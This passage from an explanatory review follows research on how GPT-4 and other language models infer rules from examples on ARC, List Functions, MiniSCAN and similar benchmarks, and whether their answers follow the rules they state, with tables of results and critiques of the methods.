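tasks, nearly as large as the difference itself. In fact both methods faced the same tasks, which can make a comparison more precise. How much more precise depends on which tasks each method solved, and the totals leave that open. If the rules solved everything that programs alone solved and seven more, chance would produce such a one-sided result less than 2% of the time. If instead the rules gained 12 tasks and lost 5, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 14% of the time.

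Revision may also account for most of the gain. Before any revision, the summarised rules led to 24 solved tasks, only one more than programs alone, and both methods had 64 programs to choose from. Wang and colleagues mention no revision for the programs-only method, so six of the seven extra tasks could have come from the error messages. On the 40 tasks in the first version, the two methods tied at 17.5% before revision. With three rounds of revision, programs alone might well have matched the summarised rules on ARC.

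The evidence that a good sentence helps is stronger. With human-written rules, GPT-4 solved 38 tasks before revision, using only eight programs per rule. Without rules, it solved 23 tasks using 64 programs. So GPT-4 did use the human-written rules, but its own summaries were less useful. The researchers noticed that these summaries often became vague and sometimes left out a correct rule.

Wang and colleagues did not need summaries on two simpler benchmarks, because it was practical to turn every rule into a program. For 1D-ARC, GPT-4 wrote 16 rules and four programs for each. For List Functions, it wrote 64 rules and one program for each, because a correct rule almost always led to a correct program. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

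| Benchmark | Tasks | Direct prediction | Programs only | Rules, then programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D-ARC | 108 | 39.6 | 61.1 | 73.1 |
| List Functions | 100 | 31 | 59 | 69 |
| SyGuS | 89 | | 94.3 | 94.3 |

The comparison between the last two columns is fairer on 1D-ARC and List Functions than on ARC. The programs-only method had at least as many programs to choose from (80 against 64 on 1D-ARC, 64 each on List Functions), and the researchers describe no revision for either method. The gain on each benchmark is uncertain by itself, but the average gain is about 11 points with a standard error of about 5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Writing a rule first probably helped GPT-4 find the right program on these puzzles.

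The verbal step did not help on SyGuS, a set of text-editing tasks like those Excel can automate from examples. GPT-4 solved 84 of the 89 tasks with or without English rules, and three of the other five had mistakes in their examples, so there was almost no room for improvement. In this setup, a program counts as correct if it fits all the examples given. No examples are held out, so the score shows that GPT-4 can fit the examples but doesn't measure how often its programs would work on new text.

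### Where the other tasks were lost

GPT-4 wrote 64 rules for each of the 100 ARC tasks, and human annotators found a correct one for 49 tasks. For the other 51, the search had usually failed before GPT-4 wrote any code. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 could recognise points, lines, rectangles, repetition and symmetry in the rows of digits. It had trouble with more complex shapes, very large grids, and rules in which a shape moves, changes size or contains another. A row of 1D-ARC is much easier to read as text, and 16 attempts were enough to produce reasonable rules for those tasks.

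Of the 49 tasks with a correct rule, 33 led to a correct program when a person picked the rule. GPT-4 failed on task 444801d8, for example, even with a correct rule. The solver has to find an irregular shape and fill it in an irregular pattern, and the researchers thought a human programmer would find the task difficult too.

Other programs failed because GPT-4 misread a human-written rule that would be clear to a person. Task 363442ee has a coloured pattern on the left and blue squares on the right, and the solver must redraw the pattern around each blue square. GPT-4 took the human-written rule's "color pattern on the left side" to mean the first three columns of the grid and wrote an incorrect program. GPT-4's own rule mentions a "3x3 colored square" instead, and from that it wrote a correct program.

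The summarising step also reduced the number of tasks solved. Summarised rules solved 28 of the 49 tasks, compared with 33 for the rules a person picked.

The human-written rules came from LARC, a collection that Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues presented in *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (2021). They created it with a two-player game. The describer looks at the examples of an ARC task and writes instructions. The builder, without seeing the examples, has to draw the output for a new input from the instructions alone. For 354 of the 400 tasks, a builder drew the correct output from at least one description. About half of the builders' individual attempts succeeded.

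Acquaviva and colleagues labelled 532 phrases from successful descriptions and found that comments to set the scene, and checks for the builder to make, were about as common as direct instructions. These comments and checks help a person decide which of several meanings the describer had in mind, but a system that translates each phrase into code will misread them.

Wang and colleagues write that the score for human-selected rules is "on par" with the score for human-written ones. This was true in the first version, where both reached 37.5% on 40 tasks. On the 100 tasks, human-selected rules score 33% and human-written ones 45%, so the phrase appears to be left over from the earlier draft. The abstract on the conference's website also still has the 40-task scores.

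Human-written rules led to 12 more solved tasks than GPT-4's best rules, with a standard error of about 7. This gap suggests that better proposals would have helped, whereas equal scores would have meant that programming was the main obstacle. But 55 tasks remained unsolved even with human-written rules, so better proposals would not have been enough.

GPT-4 may have seen some of this material during training, since ARC, LARC and SyGuS are all public. To test for this, the researchers gave GPT-4 some examples from a task and asked for the others, which it could not produce. They also argue that memorisation cannot easily explain why the full method did so much better than direct prediction. This is a good argument against memorised output grids as the explanation, since they should have helped direct prediction too, but it is weaker against memorised LARC descriptions, which would mainly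 help a method that starts by writing a description.

### The cost of testing a rule

Testing one English rule with GPT-4 cost up to $1.50, which covered eight programs and two rounds of revision. At that price, testing all 64 rules could cost $96 per task, or $9,600 for 100 tasks. Reducing the 64 rules to eight lowered the maximum to $12 per task. The actual cost was often lower because the search stopped as soon as a program fit the examples.

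Wang and colleagues also tried to save money on the 40 tasks by using GPT-3, an older model, to rank the rules by how probable each one made the examples. They tested this on 21 tasks for which GPT-4 had found a correct rule. Only 10 of these had a correct rule in the top 16, so keeping just the best-ranked rules would have discarded many correct ones.

GPT-3.5 was about 20 times cheaper than GPT-4, but the rules it proposed for ARC were mostly meaningless. It was more useful for turning rules into programs. With human-written rules and 128 programs per task, it solved 13 of the 40 tasks, while GPT-4 solved 15 with eight programs and two rounds of revision. Ellis's experiment with Llama 2 showed a similar pattern, in which the weaker model translated sentences into Python well but proposed worse sentences.

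The researchers also tried a tool called Parsel, which breaks a program into smaller functions and tests many combinations of them. With human-written rules, Parsel raised the number of tasks solved from 15 to 19 out of 40. But it seemed to do harm with GPT-4's own rules. On 13 tasks for which GPT-4 had correct rules, the number solved fell from 12 to 9. The researchers suspected that each extra translation, from rule to outline to code, could introduce an error.

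Trying more candidates is worthwhile only if the system can recognise a correct program when it finds one. On these puzzles it nearly always could, since Wang and colleagues found only one task in which a program fitted every seen example but failed on the held-out input. They therefore regard the result with human-selected rules as a rough lower bound on what GPT-4 could achieve if the system tested all 64 rules.

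The seen examples test a program well here because each ARC output contains so much detail. There are $10^{18}$ ways to fill a grid of 3 rows and 6 columns with ten colours, so a wrong program is unlikely to produce the right one by luck. In a Bongard problem, a rule only has to put each drawing on the correct side, so accidental rules like the ones about perimeter are much more likely to fit. The researchers warn that false positives could be more common in other kinds of inductive problem.

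The paper also relates its method to Bayesian inference. If nearly every program that fits the examples is correct, those programs hardly need to be weighed against one another. The method then approximates importance sampling, with GPT-4 supplying the candidates. A program that fits the examples may still differ from the intended rule on untested inputs, as the two programs for the copying task do.

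### The sentence as a hint

The prompt that Wang and colleagues use for the programming step first shows the seen examples, then asks for a program that transforms each input into its output. The English rule comes last, introduced by "Hint: You may want to use the following guidance". GPT-4 could write a good program from this prompt while ignoring the rule.

The examples influence the program in two further ways. The computer uses them to choose among the eight programs for a rule, so a vague sentence can succeed if one of the eight interpretations happens to fit. During revision, GPT-4 sees the correct output for an example that its program got wrong, and it can change the program to match that output even if the change doesn't follow the English rule. According to the researchers' pseudocode, the final program should be consistent with both the examples and the rule, but the system checks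 only the examples.

GPT-4 may have solved some tasks without a correct English rule. For two of the 30 tasks it solved with summarised rules, the annotators had found no correct rule among the original 64. The summary may have combined several wrong rules into a right one, or GPT-4 may have worked out the program from the examples, as it did when it solved 23 tasks without any English rules.

Human-written rules raised the number of solved tasks well above 23, so the sentences influenced the programs in general. But this does not show whether the sentence mattered in a particular case.

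Hiding the examples from the program writer, as Ellis did in the number game, would remove part of this uncertainty, but it would make ARC tasks harder to solve. Acquaviva and colleagues had tried it before GPT-4, with a network that took a LARC description and predicted which of 103 hand-made grid operations a program would need. A search program then built candidates from those operations. With the description alone, the system solved at most 1 of 183 tasks. When the researchers also used the examples to reject bad candidates, it solved 22, compared with 18 for a search that used the examples and no description. GPT-4 is far better at reading instructions and writing code, so hiding the examples would probably lower its score less.

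### GPT-4 as the applier

Wang and colleagues also tested their method without programs to see how much the programs contributed. In this version, GPT-4 worked from a rule in English and wrote the output grid itself. It solved 19 of the 100 ARC tasks, only two more than with direct prediction. The score was the same whether GPT-4 or people had written the rules.

GPT-4 had solved 45 tasks when it turned the human-written rules into programs. Evidently, it could program many rules that it could not carry out reliably on a grid. The builders in the LARC game, who also had to produce the grid themselves, succeeded in about half of their attempts without seeing any examples.

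A likely reason is that an ARC answer counts only if every cell is correct. Suppose a model writes each cell correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent. It would get a 3 by 6 grid entirely right 83% of the time, a 10 by 10 grid 37% of the time, and a 20 by 20 grid 2% of the time. A program avoids these errors by applying the same operation to every cell, so it need not get longer as the grid grows.

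The gap between 19 and 45 probably exaggerates how much better a computer is than GPT-4 at applying rules. In the programming version, GPT-4 had eight attempts at writing a program for each rule and up to three rounds of revision, and the computer could test every attempt on the seen examples. Without revision the score was 38, but that score still benefits from choosing the best of eight programs. A fairer comparison would use one program per rule, or let GPT-4 apply each rule to the seen examples first and discard the rules that seemed to fail.

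Better rules did not improve the answers, which is striking even with this reservation. GPT-4's own rules must have been wrong for many of the tasks, since even 64 attempts produced a correct one for only 49. If GPT-4 had applied the rules carefully, replacing its own with human-written ones should have raised the score. Perhaps it tried to follow the human-written rules but made too many mistakes. Or perhaps it mostly ignored them and continued the pattern in the examples, which would explain why its score was so close to that of direct prediction.

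## October 2023: refining rules, and failing to apply them

In Wang and colleagues' system, a vague English rule could still lead to a correct program, because GPT-4 had the examples in its prompt when it wrote the program. A month later, *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) described a similar system in which the applier receives only a rule and one input. It never receives the pairs of inputs and outputs that the rule should explain, so it cannot use them to work out what the rule leaves out. This system also revises rules that fail, whereas Wang and colleagues revised only the programs.

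The researchers cared more about learning how language models do induction than about getting high scores, so they kept the search small. GPT-4 wrote at most five rules per round, for at most three rounds.

### The refinement loop

1. GPT-4 reads the $k$ seen examples and writes $N$ rules.
2. The applier runs each rule on the input of every seen example.
3. The system scores each rule by the share of outputs it gets right, and picks the rule with the highest score.
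4. If that rule gets everything right, the search stops. If not, GPT-4 sees the rule again with a list of its failures. Each entry gives the input, the expected output and the output that the rule produced.
5. GPT-4 writes $N$ new rules, and the loop repeats for up to $T$ rounds.

Write $I(h)$ for the function that the applier makes out of the text of rule $h$. The score is

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\big[I(h)(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

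and the choice in round $t$, from the set $H^t$ of rules written in that round, is

$$h^{t*} = \arg\max_{h \in H^t} s(h).$$

The paper illustrates the loop with three lists:

```
1 2 3   →  1
2 3 4   →  2
5 1     →  5
```

Suppose GPT-4 first writes "select the smallest item". This rule outputs 1, 2 and 1 for the three lists, so it scores 2/3. The feedback gives the one failure, where the input was 5 1, the expected output was 5 and the actual output was 1. The rule worked on the first two lists only because they were in increasing order, which made their smallest item also their first. Given this feedback, GPT-4 writes "select the first item", which scores 3/3, and the search stops.

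This procedure keeps a single rule from each round and assigns no weights to rules, whereas Ellis kept every candidate and averaged over them. The search ends when a rule fits all the seen examples, even if another rule would fit them too.

### Four datasets

| Dataset | Tasks | Seen examples | Held-out examples | Form of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 100 | 6 | 4 | a label for each object |
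| MiniSCAN | 100 | 14 | 10 | grammar rules |
| List Functions | 250 | 8 | 8 | English |
| MiniARC | 130 | 3 | 3 | English |

In ACRE, certain objects turn on a light. Each example lists some objects and shows whether the light is on, and the solver must label every object as one that triggers the light, one that doesn't, or undetermined. A few lines of code then use these labels to predict the light's state for a new group of objects.

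MiniSCAN is a small puzzle that involves translating commands in made-up words into sequences of colours. For example, "siun mcneilt" might become BLUE BLUE BLUE. GPT-4 has to write a grammar that produces these translations. One rule could turn "siun" into BLUE, and another could turn anything followed by "mcneilt" into three copies of itself. Each rule also has a priority, which determines which rule a parser tries first when several apply.

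Only List Functions and MiniARC use hypotheses in ordinary English. For these, GPT-4 receives the rule with a note on the input and output format and translates it into a Python function, which a computer then runs. The researchers looked through these programs and found that they often matched the English rules.

The selection of MiniARC tasks already somewhat favoured rules that are easy to put into words. Qiu and colleagues removed 19 of the original 149 tasks because they relied heavily on matching patterns, such as replacing one particular shape with another, which is hard to describe in general terms.

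### Right answers and solved tasks

Each cell in the table below gives raw accuracy and then task accuracy, in percent. For the majority vote, GPT-4 predicts each output directly five times and the system takes the most common answer. In the self-checking version, GPT-4 supplies its own feedback instead of getting it from the computer.

| Method | ACRE | MiniSCAN | List Functions | MiniARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
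| Direct prediction | 64.0 / 28.0 | 61.7 / 0.0 | 65.1 / 39.6 | 33.1 / 13.8 |
| Majority vote of five | 65.0 / 29.0 | 61.1 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 38.0 | 31.3 / 13.1 |
| GPT-4 checks itself | 70.0 / 32.0 | 46.3 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 52.0 | 15.1 / 9.2 |
| One rule, one round | 78.2 / 45.0 | 77.0 / 46.0 | 51.6 / 42.4 | 5.9 / 3.8 |
| Five rules, one round | 79.8 / 48.0 | 86.6 / 70.0 | 62.4 / 52.4 | 12.8 / 9.2 |
| One rule, three rounds | 77.8 / 47.0 | 98.2 / 95.0 | 61.7 / 52.8 | 10.1 / 6.9 |
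| Five rules, three rounds | 82.5 / 59.0 | 93.3 / 85.0 | 71.2 / 61.2 | 18.7 / 14.6 |

Refinement clearly beats direct prediction on ACRE, MiniSCAN and List Functions. On MiniARC, its raw accuracy is much lower, and it leads in task accuracy by only one task, 19 to 18. Qiu and colleagues suspect that many of the remaining MiniARC tasks still favor pattern matching, which direct prediction does well.

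Sampling more rules and revising them help about equally on List Functions, and the two together help more than either alone. On MiniSCAN, the search solved ten fewer tasks with five rules per round than with one. Qiu and colleagues suggest overfitting as the cause. The score counts only seen examples, while MiniSCAN tests new combinations of words, so a grammar with a high score may not work on those.

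The search cost far less than the $12 per task that Wang and colleagues could spend on ARC. At GPT-4's prices at the time, a MiniSCAN task cost 4.5 cents on average, less than the 7.9 cents for direct prediction, because the system reuses one grammar for all ten held-out commands. A MiniARC task cost 36.5 cents, compared with 6.4 cents for direct prediction.

The two measures can rank the methods in opposite orders. On List Functions, a single unrevised rule got 51.6% of the examples right, compared with 65.1% for direct prediction, but it solved slightly more whole tasks, 42.4% against 39.6%. A rule is right or wrong on many examples at once, so on the tasks that each method did not fully solve, the single rule got only about 16% of examples right, while direct prediction got about 42%.

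GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, show the same reversal on this benchmark even with the full search. When Claude 2 wrote rules, its raw accuracy fell from 51.4% to 42.8%, but its task accuracy rose from 24.4% to 36.0%. Llama 2, a weaker proposer, gained only on ACRE, and its grammars for MiniSCAN produced no correct outputs.

In direct prediction, GPT-4 answers each held-out example in a separate call, so it need not treat them all the same way. It might copy the output of a similar-looking list it has seen, or get a short list right by a method that fails on a long one. Qiu and colleagues therefore suggest that some correct answers did not come from the computation the puzzle calls for.

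That is plausible, but the gap between the measures can't prove it. A model that has the right rule in some internal form and applies it correctly 90% of the time would get all eight held-out lists right only 43% of the time, if its errors are independent. A high raw score with a low task score could come from having no rule, several inconsistent rules, or one good rule applied unreliably.

The researchers also tested both methods on bigger puzzles. They kept the seen examples the same but used the true programs to generate longer held-out lists, and they made larger MiniARC grids by hand. Direct prediction lost a lot of accuracy. Rules generally lost less, but on MiniARC their task accuracy held up no better than direct prediction's, and direct prediction still led in raw accuracy by a smaller margin.

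A rule can fail this test too. One of the paper's examples turns 9 7 1 8 2 3 into 7 1 8, and the correct rule is to remove the first number and the last two. "Keep the second, third and fourth numbers" also fits this example but gives the wrong answer on longer lists. But a correct program is as reliable on a long list as on a short one, so part of the advantage of rules over direct prediction on bigger puzzles comes from the computer's accuracy and doesn't show that direct prediction lacked a rule.

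Qiu and colleagues also had GPT-4 write its hypotheses directly in Python instead of English. The Python hypotheses solved 65.6% of the List Functions tasks and 13.8% of MiniARC, while the English rules solved 61.2% and 14.6%. The difference on List Functions is 11 tasks out of 250, about one standard error. Wang and colleagues had gained ten tasks in a hundred on the same benchmark by writing English first, but they gave the model writing the code the examples as well as the English rule. Qiu and colleagues' results show no sign that English improves accuracy when the code is written from the rule alone, but they suggest that using readable rules need not reduce accuracy much.

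### Patches and descriptions of single cells

GPT-4's revisions were usually small. In one case, its first rule was "Remove the value 2 from the input list." After feedback, it changed the rule to removing 6 if the list contained a 6, and otherwise removing 2. The researchers saw several cases like this, where GPT-4 added an exception for the example its rule had failed on and left the rest of the rule unchanged.

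The scoring formula favors patching a rule with exceptions, because the score rises with each additional example the rule gets right and there is no penalty for complexity. A rule with an exception for every failure would score 100% without explaining anything. Depeweg and colleagues preferred short rules, and the Bayesian systems had priors that could make such patchwork unlikely. Here the only protection is GPT-4's own tendency to write reasonable rules. When its first idea was completely wrong, patching rarely led to the right one.

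Qiu and colleagues compared GPT-4's rules with human ones on 50 tasks each from List Functions and MiniARC. Three paid workers wrote a rule for each task, and others compared each human rule with GPT-4's. On List Functions, the raters found the rules about equally clear, though GPT-4's sometimes fit the examples less well. On MiniARC, they preferred the human rules by a wide margin for both clarity and fit. The raters barely agreed about clarity (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) but agreed more about fit (0.53), so the judgments about fit are more reliable.

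One MiniARC task works like Tetris. The yellow blocks fall, and any row they complete disappears. Both human rules printed in the paper describe it in those terms. GPT-4 described what happens to individual cells, without mentioning falling: a 4 becomes 0, a 1 between two 0s stays 1, a 1 in the bottom row stays 1, and everything else becomes 0.

A list puzzle from the same comparison shows how a rule can be right and still be hard to trust:

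```
97 97 97 97          →  97 97 97
4 4 4                →  4 4
33 0 4 1 2 24 66     →  (empty)
76 42 17 76 17       →  76 17
```

GPT-4's rule starts with "Remove the last occurrence of each unique number", which is enough to produce all four outputs. It then adds an exception for numbers that appear more than twice, but the exception just repeats the main rule. One of the workers instead wrote that the output should keep only numbers that duplicate earlier ones. This rule also fits the four examples, but it turns 1 2 2 1 into 2 1, while GPT-4's rule gives 1 2.

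Listing likely ideas in the prompt, such as reflection, movement, counting and Tetris, made some of GPT-4's MiniARC rules more readable. For one task, GPT-4 had given instructions for copying elements from one row to another, and with the list it wrote that the grid "is mirrored along its main diagonal". Accuracy stayed the same, with 14.6% of tasks solved either way. Qiu and colleagues suggest this may be because people's expressive language is often ambiguous, while a program needs precision. The same possible explanation applies to the LARC descriptions.

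### Wrong examples and unfamiliar words

Qiu and colleagues also tested the effect of incorrect examples by replacing one or two numbers in the outputs of some seen examples from List Functions. GPT-4 with the full search did substantially worse when one of the eight examples was wrong, and worse again with each increase in the number of wrong examples. A warning in the prompt that some examples might be noisy helped, but the loss remained large.

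For other set-ups the paper gives exact figures. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Set-up | No wrong examples | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one rule, one round | 42.4 | 38.8 | 23.6 | 12.4 |
| GPT-3.5, full search | 35.6 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| Claude 2, full search | 36.0 | 13.2 | 8.0 | 4.4 |

With one wrong example, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 lost more than half of their solved tasks, while GPT-4 without refinement lost less than a tenth. Because the models differ, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refinement, but refinement may well make noise more harmful. If one of eight examples is wrong, the true rule scores 7/8. The loop then reports the wrong example to the model as a failure and asks for a new rule, and a rule with an exception for that example can score 8/8 and be chosen instead. To prevent this, Ellis allows a small probability $\epsilon$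 of a stray example, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues use fuzzy rules.

People also do worse when some examples are wrong. In a version of the rating study with one wrong example in eight, the share of rules that raters judged to fit at least as well as the competing rule fell by 58% for GPT-4 and 39% for people. With a warning about noise, the share fell by similar amounts, 31% for GPT-4 and 34% for people. *Patterns Over Principles* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later treated induction from noisy examples as a separate task.

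For the other disturbance, Qiu and colleagues replaced the colour names in MiniSCAN with made-up words, so that "dax" might become "zup" instead of RED. This left the logic of the puzzle unchanged, because a grammar works the same whatever its symbols are. GPT-4 nevertheless wrote worse grammars, and three rounds of revision did not make up the difference. With one rule and one round, the share of tasks it solved fell from 46% to 38%, a difference not much larger than its standard error of about 7 percentage points. GPT-3.5 fell from 8% to 3% and Claude 2 from 13% to 9%. All three models did worse, but the effect was much smaller than that of wrong examples.

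### GPT-4 applies its own rules

Qiu and colleagues then gave the rules from the full search back to GPT-4, one at a time, with a held-out input and no examples. Wang and colleagues had run a similar test on ARC, but their programs had several attempts at each rule. Here both appliers use the same final rule. Each cell again gives raw accuracy and then task accuracy.

| Applier | ACRE | MiniSCAN | List Functions | MiniARC |
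|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 82.5 / 59.0 | 93.3 / 85.0 | 71.2 / 61.2 | 18.7 / 14.6 |
| GPT-4 | 77.8 / 47.0 | 67.6 / 0.0 | 65.8 / 50.0 | 10.8 / 5.4 |

GPT-4 did worse on every dataset when it applied its own rules, and on MiniSCAN the number of tasks it solved fell from 85 to 0. Asking it to think step by step did not restore its performance, and on ACRE it reduced the number of solved tasks from 47 to 25. A majority vote of five answers changed little. The other models also did worse. Claude 2's raw accuracy on MiniSCAN dropped from 41.2% to 4.0% when it applied its own grammars.

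Qiu and colleagues conclude that language models can write and improve meaningful rules without understanding them. They acknowledge that nobody should expect a language model to match a symbolic interpreter, and that earlier work had already found that models make mistakes on symbolic tasks. They base their conclusion on the size of the gap between the models and the interpreter, especially on MiniSCAN, because people who have worked out a rule can normally use it.

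GPT-4's task accuracy of zero on MiniSCAN makes it look worse at applying rules than it was. The researchers built the hundred tasks from the examples of an earlier experiment, with new made-up words each time, so the tasks are probably nearly the same puzzle with different words. If GPT-4 always mishandled one kind of command, that alone would bring its task accuracy to zero. It did use the rules, though imperfectly, since it got 67.6% of the commands right and could not have known what "siun" meant without reading the grammar.

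A large gap between the two measures doesn't show that a model answered without a rule. Direct prediction's scores of 61.7% and 0.0% on MiniSCAN seemed to suggest this, but GPT-4 scored nearly the same with only a rule in its prompt to go on.

There is good evidence that GPT-4 understood much of what it wrote in the English rules, since it could translate them into working programs without seeing the examples. Someone who understands long multiplication well enough to program it may still make mistakes doing it on paper. The comparison also favours the computer because the search keeps rules whose translations fit the seen examples. It could keep an ambiguous rule that happened to be translated into the right program, and GPT-4 could then interpret that rule differently when applying it.

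Careless execution doesn't explain all of GPT-4's errors, though, because working step by step should have reduced careless mistakes, and it didn't help. On MiniSCAN, GPT-4 may have consistently misinterpreted the notation, for example by applying the grammar rules in the wrong order. That would be a narrow failure to understand a format the researchers had explained in a few sentences. They did not test how well people apply the same rules.

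Even so, GPT-4 often did better with a rule than without one. When it applied its own rules, it solved 50.0% of the List Functions tasks, compared with 39.6% by direct prediction, and 47% of ACRE, compared with 28%. A computer had helped choose those rules, but GPT-4 also beat direct prediction on both datasets when it checked the rules itself.

Anyone relying on a readable rule needs to know how often GPT-4's answers depart from it, and the scores give a minimum. On MiniSCAN, the grammars gave the right output for 93.3% of the commands and GPT-4 for 67.6%, so in at least 25.7% of cases the grammar was right and GPT-4 gave a different answer. The same subtraction gives at least 7.9% on MiniARC, 5.4% on List Functions and 4.7% on ACRE. The true rates could be much higher, because GPT-4 may also have departed from wrong rules, sometimes reaching the correct answer. Measuring them would require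 comparing its answers with the rules' outputs instead of the answer key.

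## 2024 to 2026: do a model's answers follow the rule it states?

GPT-4 wrote mostly correct grammars for MiniSCAN but still made mistakes when it applied them. A model can also state a wrong rule and answer correctly, or state a correct rule and reach its answer some other way. Researchers therefore need separate experiments to test whether the stated rule is correct, whether the answer is correct, and whether the model used the rule to reach the answer.

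| Question | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Is the stated rule correct? | Compare it with the true rule, or have a computer run it on held-out examples |
| Can the model apply a rule that someone gives it? | Supply a rule and a new input, hide the examples, and compare the answer with what the rule implies |
| Do the model's own answers come from the rule it stated? | Change the stated rule, keep everything else the same, and see whether the answers change to match |

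A model that can still see the examples may give answers that agree with its stated rule without using the rule, as Loo and colleagues suspected of GPT-4. Checking for agreement therefore cannot show whether the model uses the rule. The only way to find out is to change the rule, for example from "twice" to "three times" in the doubling puzzle, and see whether the answers change too.

Write $A(E, r, x)$ for the answer a model gives when its prompt contains the examples $E$, the rule $r$ and a new input $x$, and write $r(x)$ for the answer that the rule implies. After an experimenter replaces $r$ with another rule $r'$, the rate of hypothesis-following is

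$$F = P\big[A(E, r', x) = r'(x) \;\big|\; r'(x) \neq r(x)\big].$$

The condition leaves out inputs on which the two rules agree, because answers to those can't show which rule the model followed. A low $F$ could mean that the model ignored the new rule or that it tried to follow it and made mistakes. Giving the model $r'$ and $x$ without the examples helps distinguish these cases, because it then has only the rule to work from.

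"Three times" contradicts the examples, so a sensible reader might take it for a typing error. A fairer test uses two rules that both fit the examples. If the only example is the line that starts with 1 3 9 7, the prompt could state either the doubling rule or the odd-number rule. For the new list 6 9 2, the answer should be 6 6 9 9 2 2 under the doubling rule and 6 9 9 2 under the odd-number rule.

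### Formulas, colours and Kalamang

Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024) came fairly close to this kind of experiment in *An Incomplete Loop*. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and two sizes of Llama 2 on new inputs, using prompts that contained examples alone, examples with the true rule, or examples with a rule that the model had written itself and selected from five candidates.

The experiments used three kinds of problem. In the simplest, the rule is a formula $f(x) = ax + b$ with whole-number coefficients between −20 and 20. A model might be given five input-output pairs, including 9 → 167 and 4 → 67, and have to work out the output for 15. The formula is $20x - 13$, so the answer is 287. The next kind, adapted from MiniSCAN, uses made-up words for colours and repetition. The hardest is translation between English and Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text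 on the web. In this task, the rules are word meanings and facts about grammar.

Supplying the true formula raised GPT-4-turbo's accuracy from 30% to 96%. The examples were in the prompt both times, so the formula must have affected the answers. But because the formula and the examples agreed, the result doesn't show which GPT-4-turbo would have followed if they had conflicted.

Formulas that the models wrote themselves also helped a great deal. In the colour language, GPT-4-turbo and the smaller Llama 2 did better with their own rules than with the true ones, although their own were sometimes wrong. This may be partly because of how the true rules are worded. They say that "bluf" means "repeat the last action twice", yet "lug bluf" translates as blue blue, and a reader could reasonably expect three blues. In Kalamang, neither the true rules nor the models' own improved most models' translations.

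The models' own rules varied widely in quality. For the formulas, GPT-4-turbo's proposed coefficients had correlations of 0.91 and 0.85 with the true ones, compared with 0.56 and 0.27 for GPT-3.5-turbo and close to zero for Llama 2. When GPT-4-turbo rated its own candidates, it chose the right meaning for the four colour words between 86% and 92% of the time, but neither GPT model got the two repetition words right more than about a quarter of the time. In Kalamang, most models got 10% to 20% of the vocabulary right, and the GPT models got only four or five of 18 grammatical features right.

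Liu and colleagues then tested whether a model that stated the right rule for a problem also tended to solve it from examples alone. For GPT-3.5-turbo on the formulas, the correlation was 0.0013. In the colour language, three of about thirty correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and one of those was negative. In Kalamang, there was a small positive link.

The correlation could not be calculated for GPT-4-turbo on the formulas because the ones it selected were so consistently correct. This is more striking than the near-zero correlation. GPT-4-turbo usually found the formula when asked for one, and its 96% score shows that it could do the arithmetic, but it was right only 30% of the time when asked for the number straight away. It had both skills that induction requires but apparently did not combine them unless the prompt made it do so.

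The correlation is between the rules a model wrote and the answers it gave in a separate prompt, where it stated no rule. It therefore shows that direct prediction and rule-writing were different skills in these models, but it cannot show whether an answer written underneath a rule depends on that rule.

Formulas would be convenient for testing whether a model's answers follow its stated rule. Suppose a model writes $20x - 12$ by mistake. If it follows this formula, it will answer 288 for an input of 15, whereas a model working correctly from the examples will answer 287. But an answer of 288 wouldn't prove that the model followed its formula, because the same mistake could have influenced both the formula and the answer. If an experimenter inserts the wrong formula instead, the source of the error is known.

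### Answers from nearby examples

In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) proposed that models answer by relying on whichever examples most resemble the new case, rather than by applying a rule.

Their puzzles apply one operation to a short list of digits. The operation might add some of the numbers, copy or swap them, overwrite them with a constant, or multiply them and add a constant. In one puzzle, [A, B, C] becomes [B+C, B+C, C], so 3 4 7 becomes 11 11 7. A program generates the puzzles, so the researchers could make as many examples as they wanted and choose how similar they were. They also presented the same operations as stories about trade, Python functions and strings of letters.

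For each set of examples, they asked the model for the rule in one prompt and for the answer to a new case in another. These are some of the results for number lists with five examples, in percent:

| Model | Rule correct, 3 numbers | Answer correct, 3 numbers | Rule correct, 8 numbers | Answer correct, 8 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 68 | 33 | 42 |
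| Claude 3.5 | 44 | 79 | 24 | 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 30 | 16 | 9 |

With short lists, every model answered correctly far more often than it stated the rule correctly. Li and colleagues conclude that the answers rarely depend on a correct rule. With lists of eight numbers, GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B stated the rule correctly more often than they answered correctly, perhaps because a longer answer allows more mistakes.

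A wrong rule can get some cases right, so a correct answer requires less than a correct rule. To address this objection, the researchers changed one of three examples so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 50% to 13% on rules and from 66% to 15% on answers. They take the similar drops as evidence that answering was no easier than stating the rule. The drops make lucky guessing unlikely, but the model could still have used partly correct rules, since those also depend on the examples.

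The same objection applies to another of their results. When models received examples one at a time, they usually gave the right answer before they could state the right rule. A perfect Bayesian learner like the one Ellis described would do the same, because the likely rules can all agree about the new case before the examples show which rule is right.

Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to write a rule and then use it. On number lists, the accuracy of its rules stayed at 46%, but the accuracy of its answers fell from 76% to 56%, which narrowed the gap from 30 points to about 10. They emphasise the remaining gap, which they see as a sign that the model disregards its rules even when told to use them. But if GPT-4o had ignored what it wrote, it should still have got the answers it could get without a rule, so its own text evidently influenced it, often for the worse.

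To study similarity, the researchers measured the distance between an example's input $x_i$ and the new input $x_t$ by the position in which they differ most:

$$d(x_i, x_t) = \max_k |x_{ik} - x_{tk}|$$

For example, 3 3 7 and 3 4 7 are at distance 1. The researchers then controlled which examples GPT-4o saw. The table gives its percentage of correct answers on lists of five numbers, where "close" means a difference of at most 1.

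| Examples shown | 3 examples | 5 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
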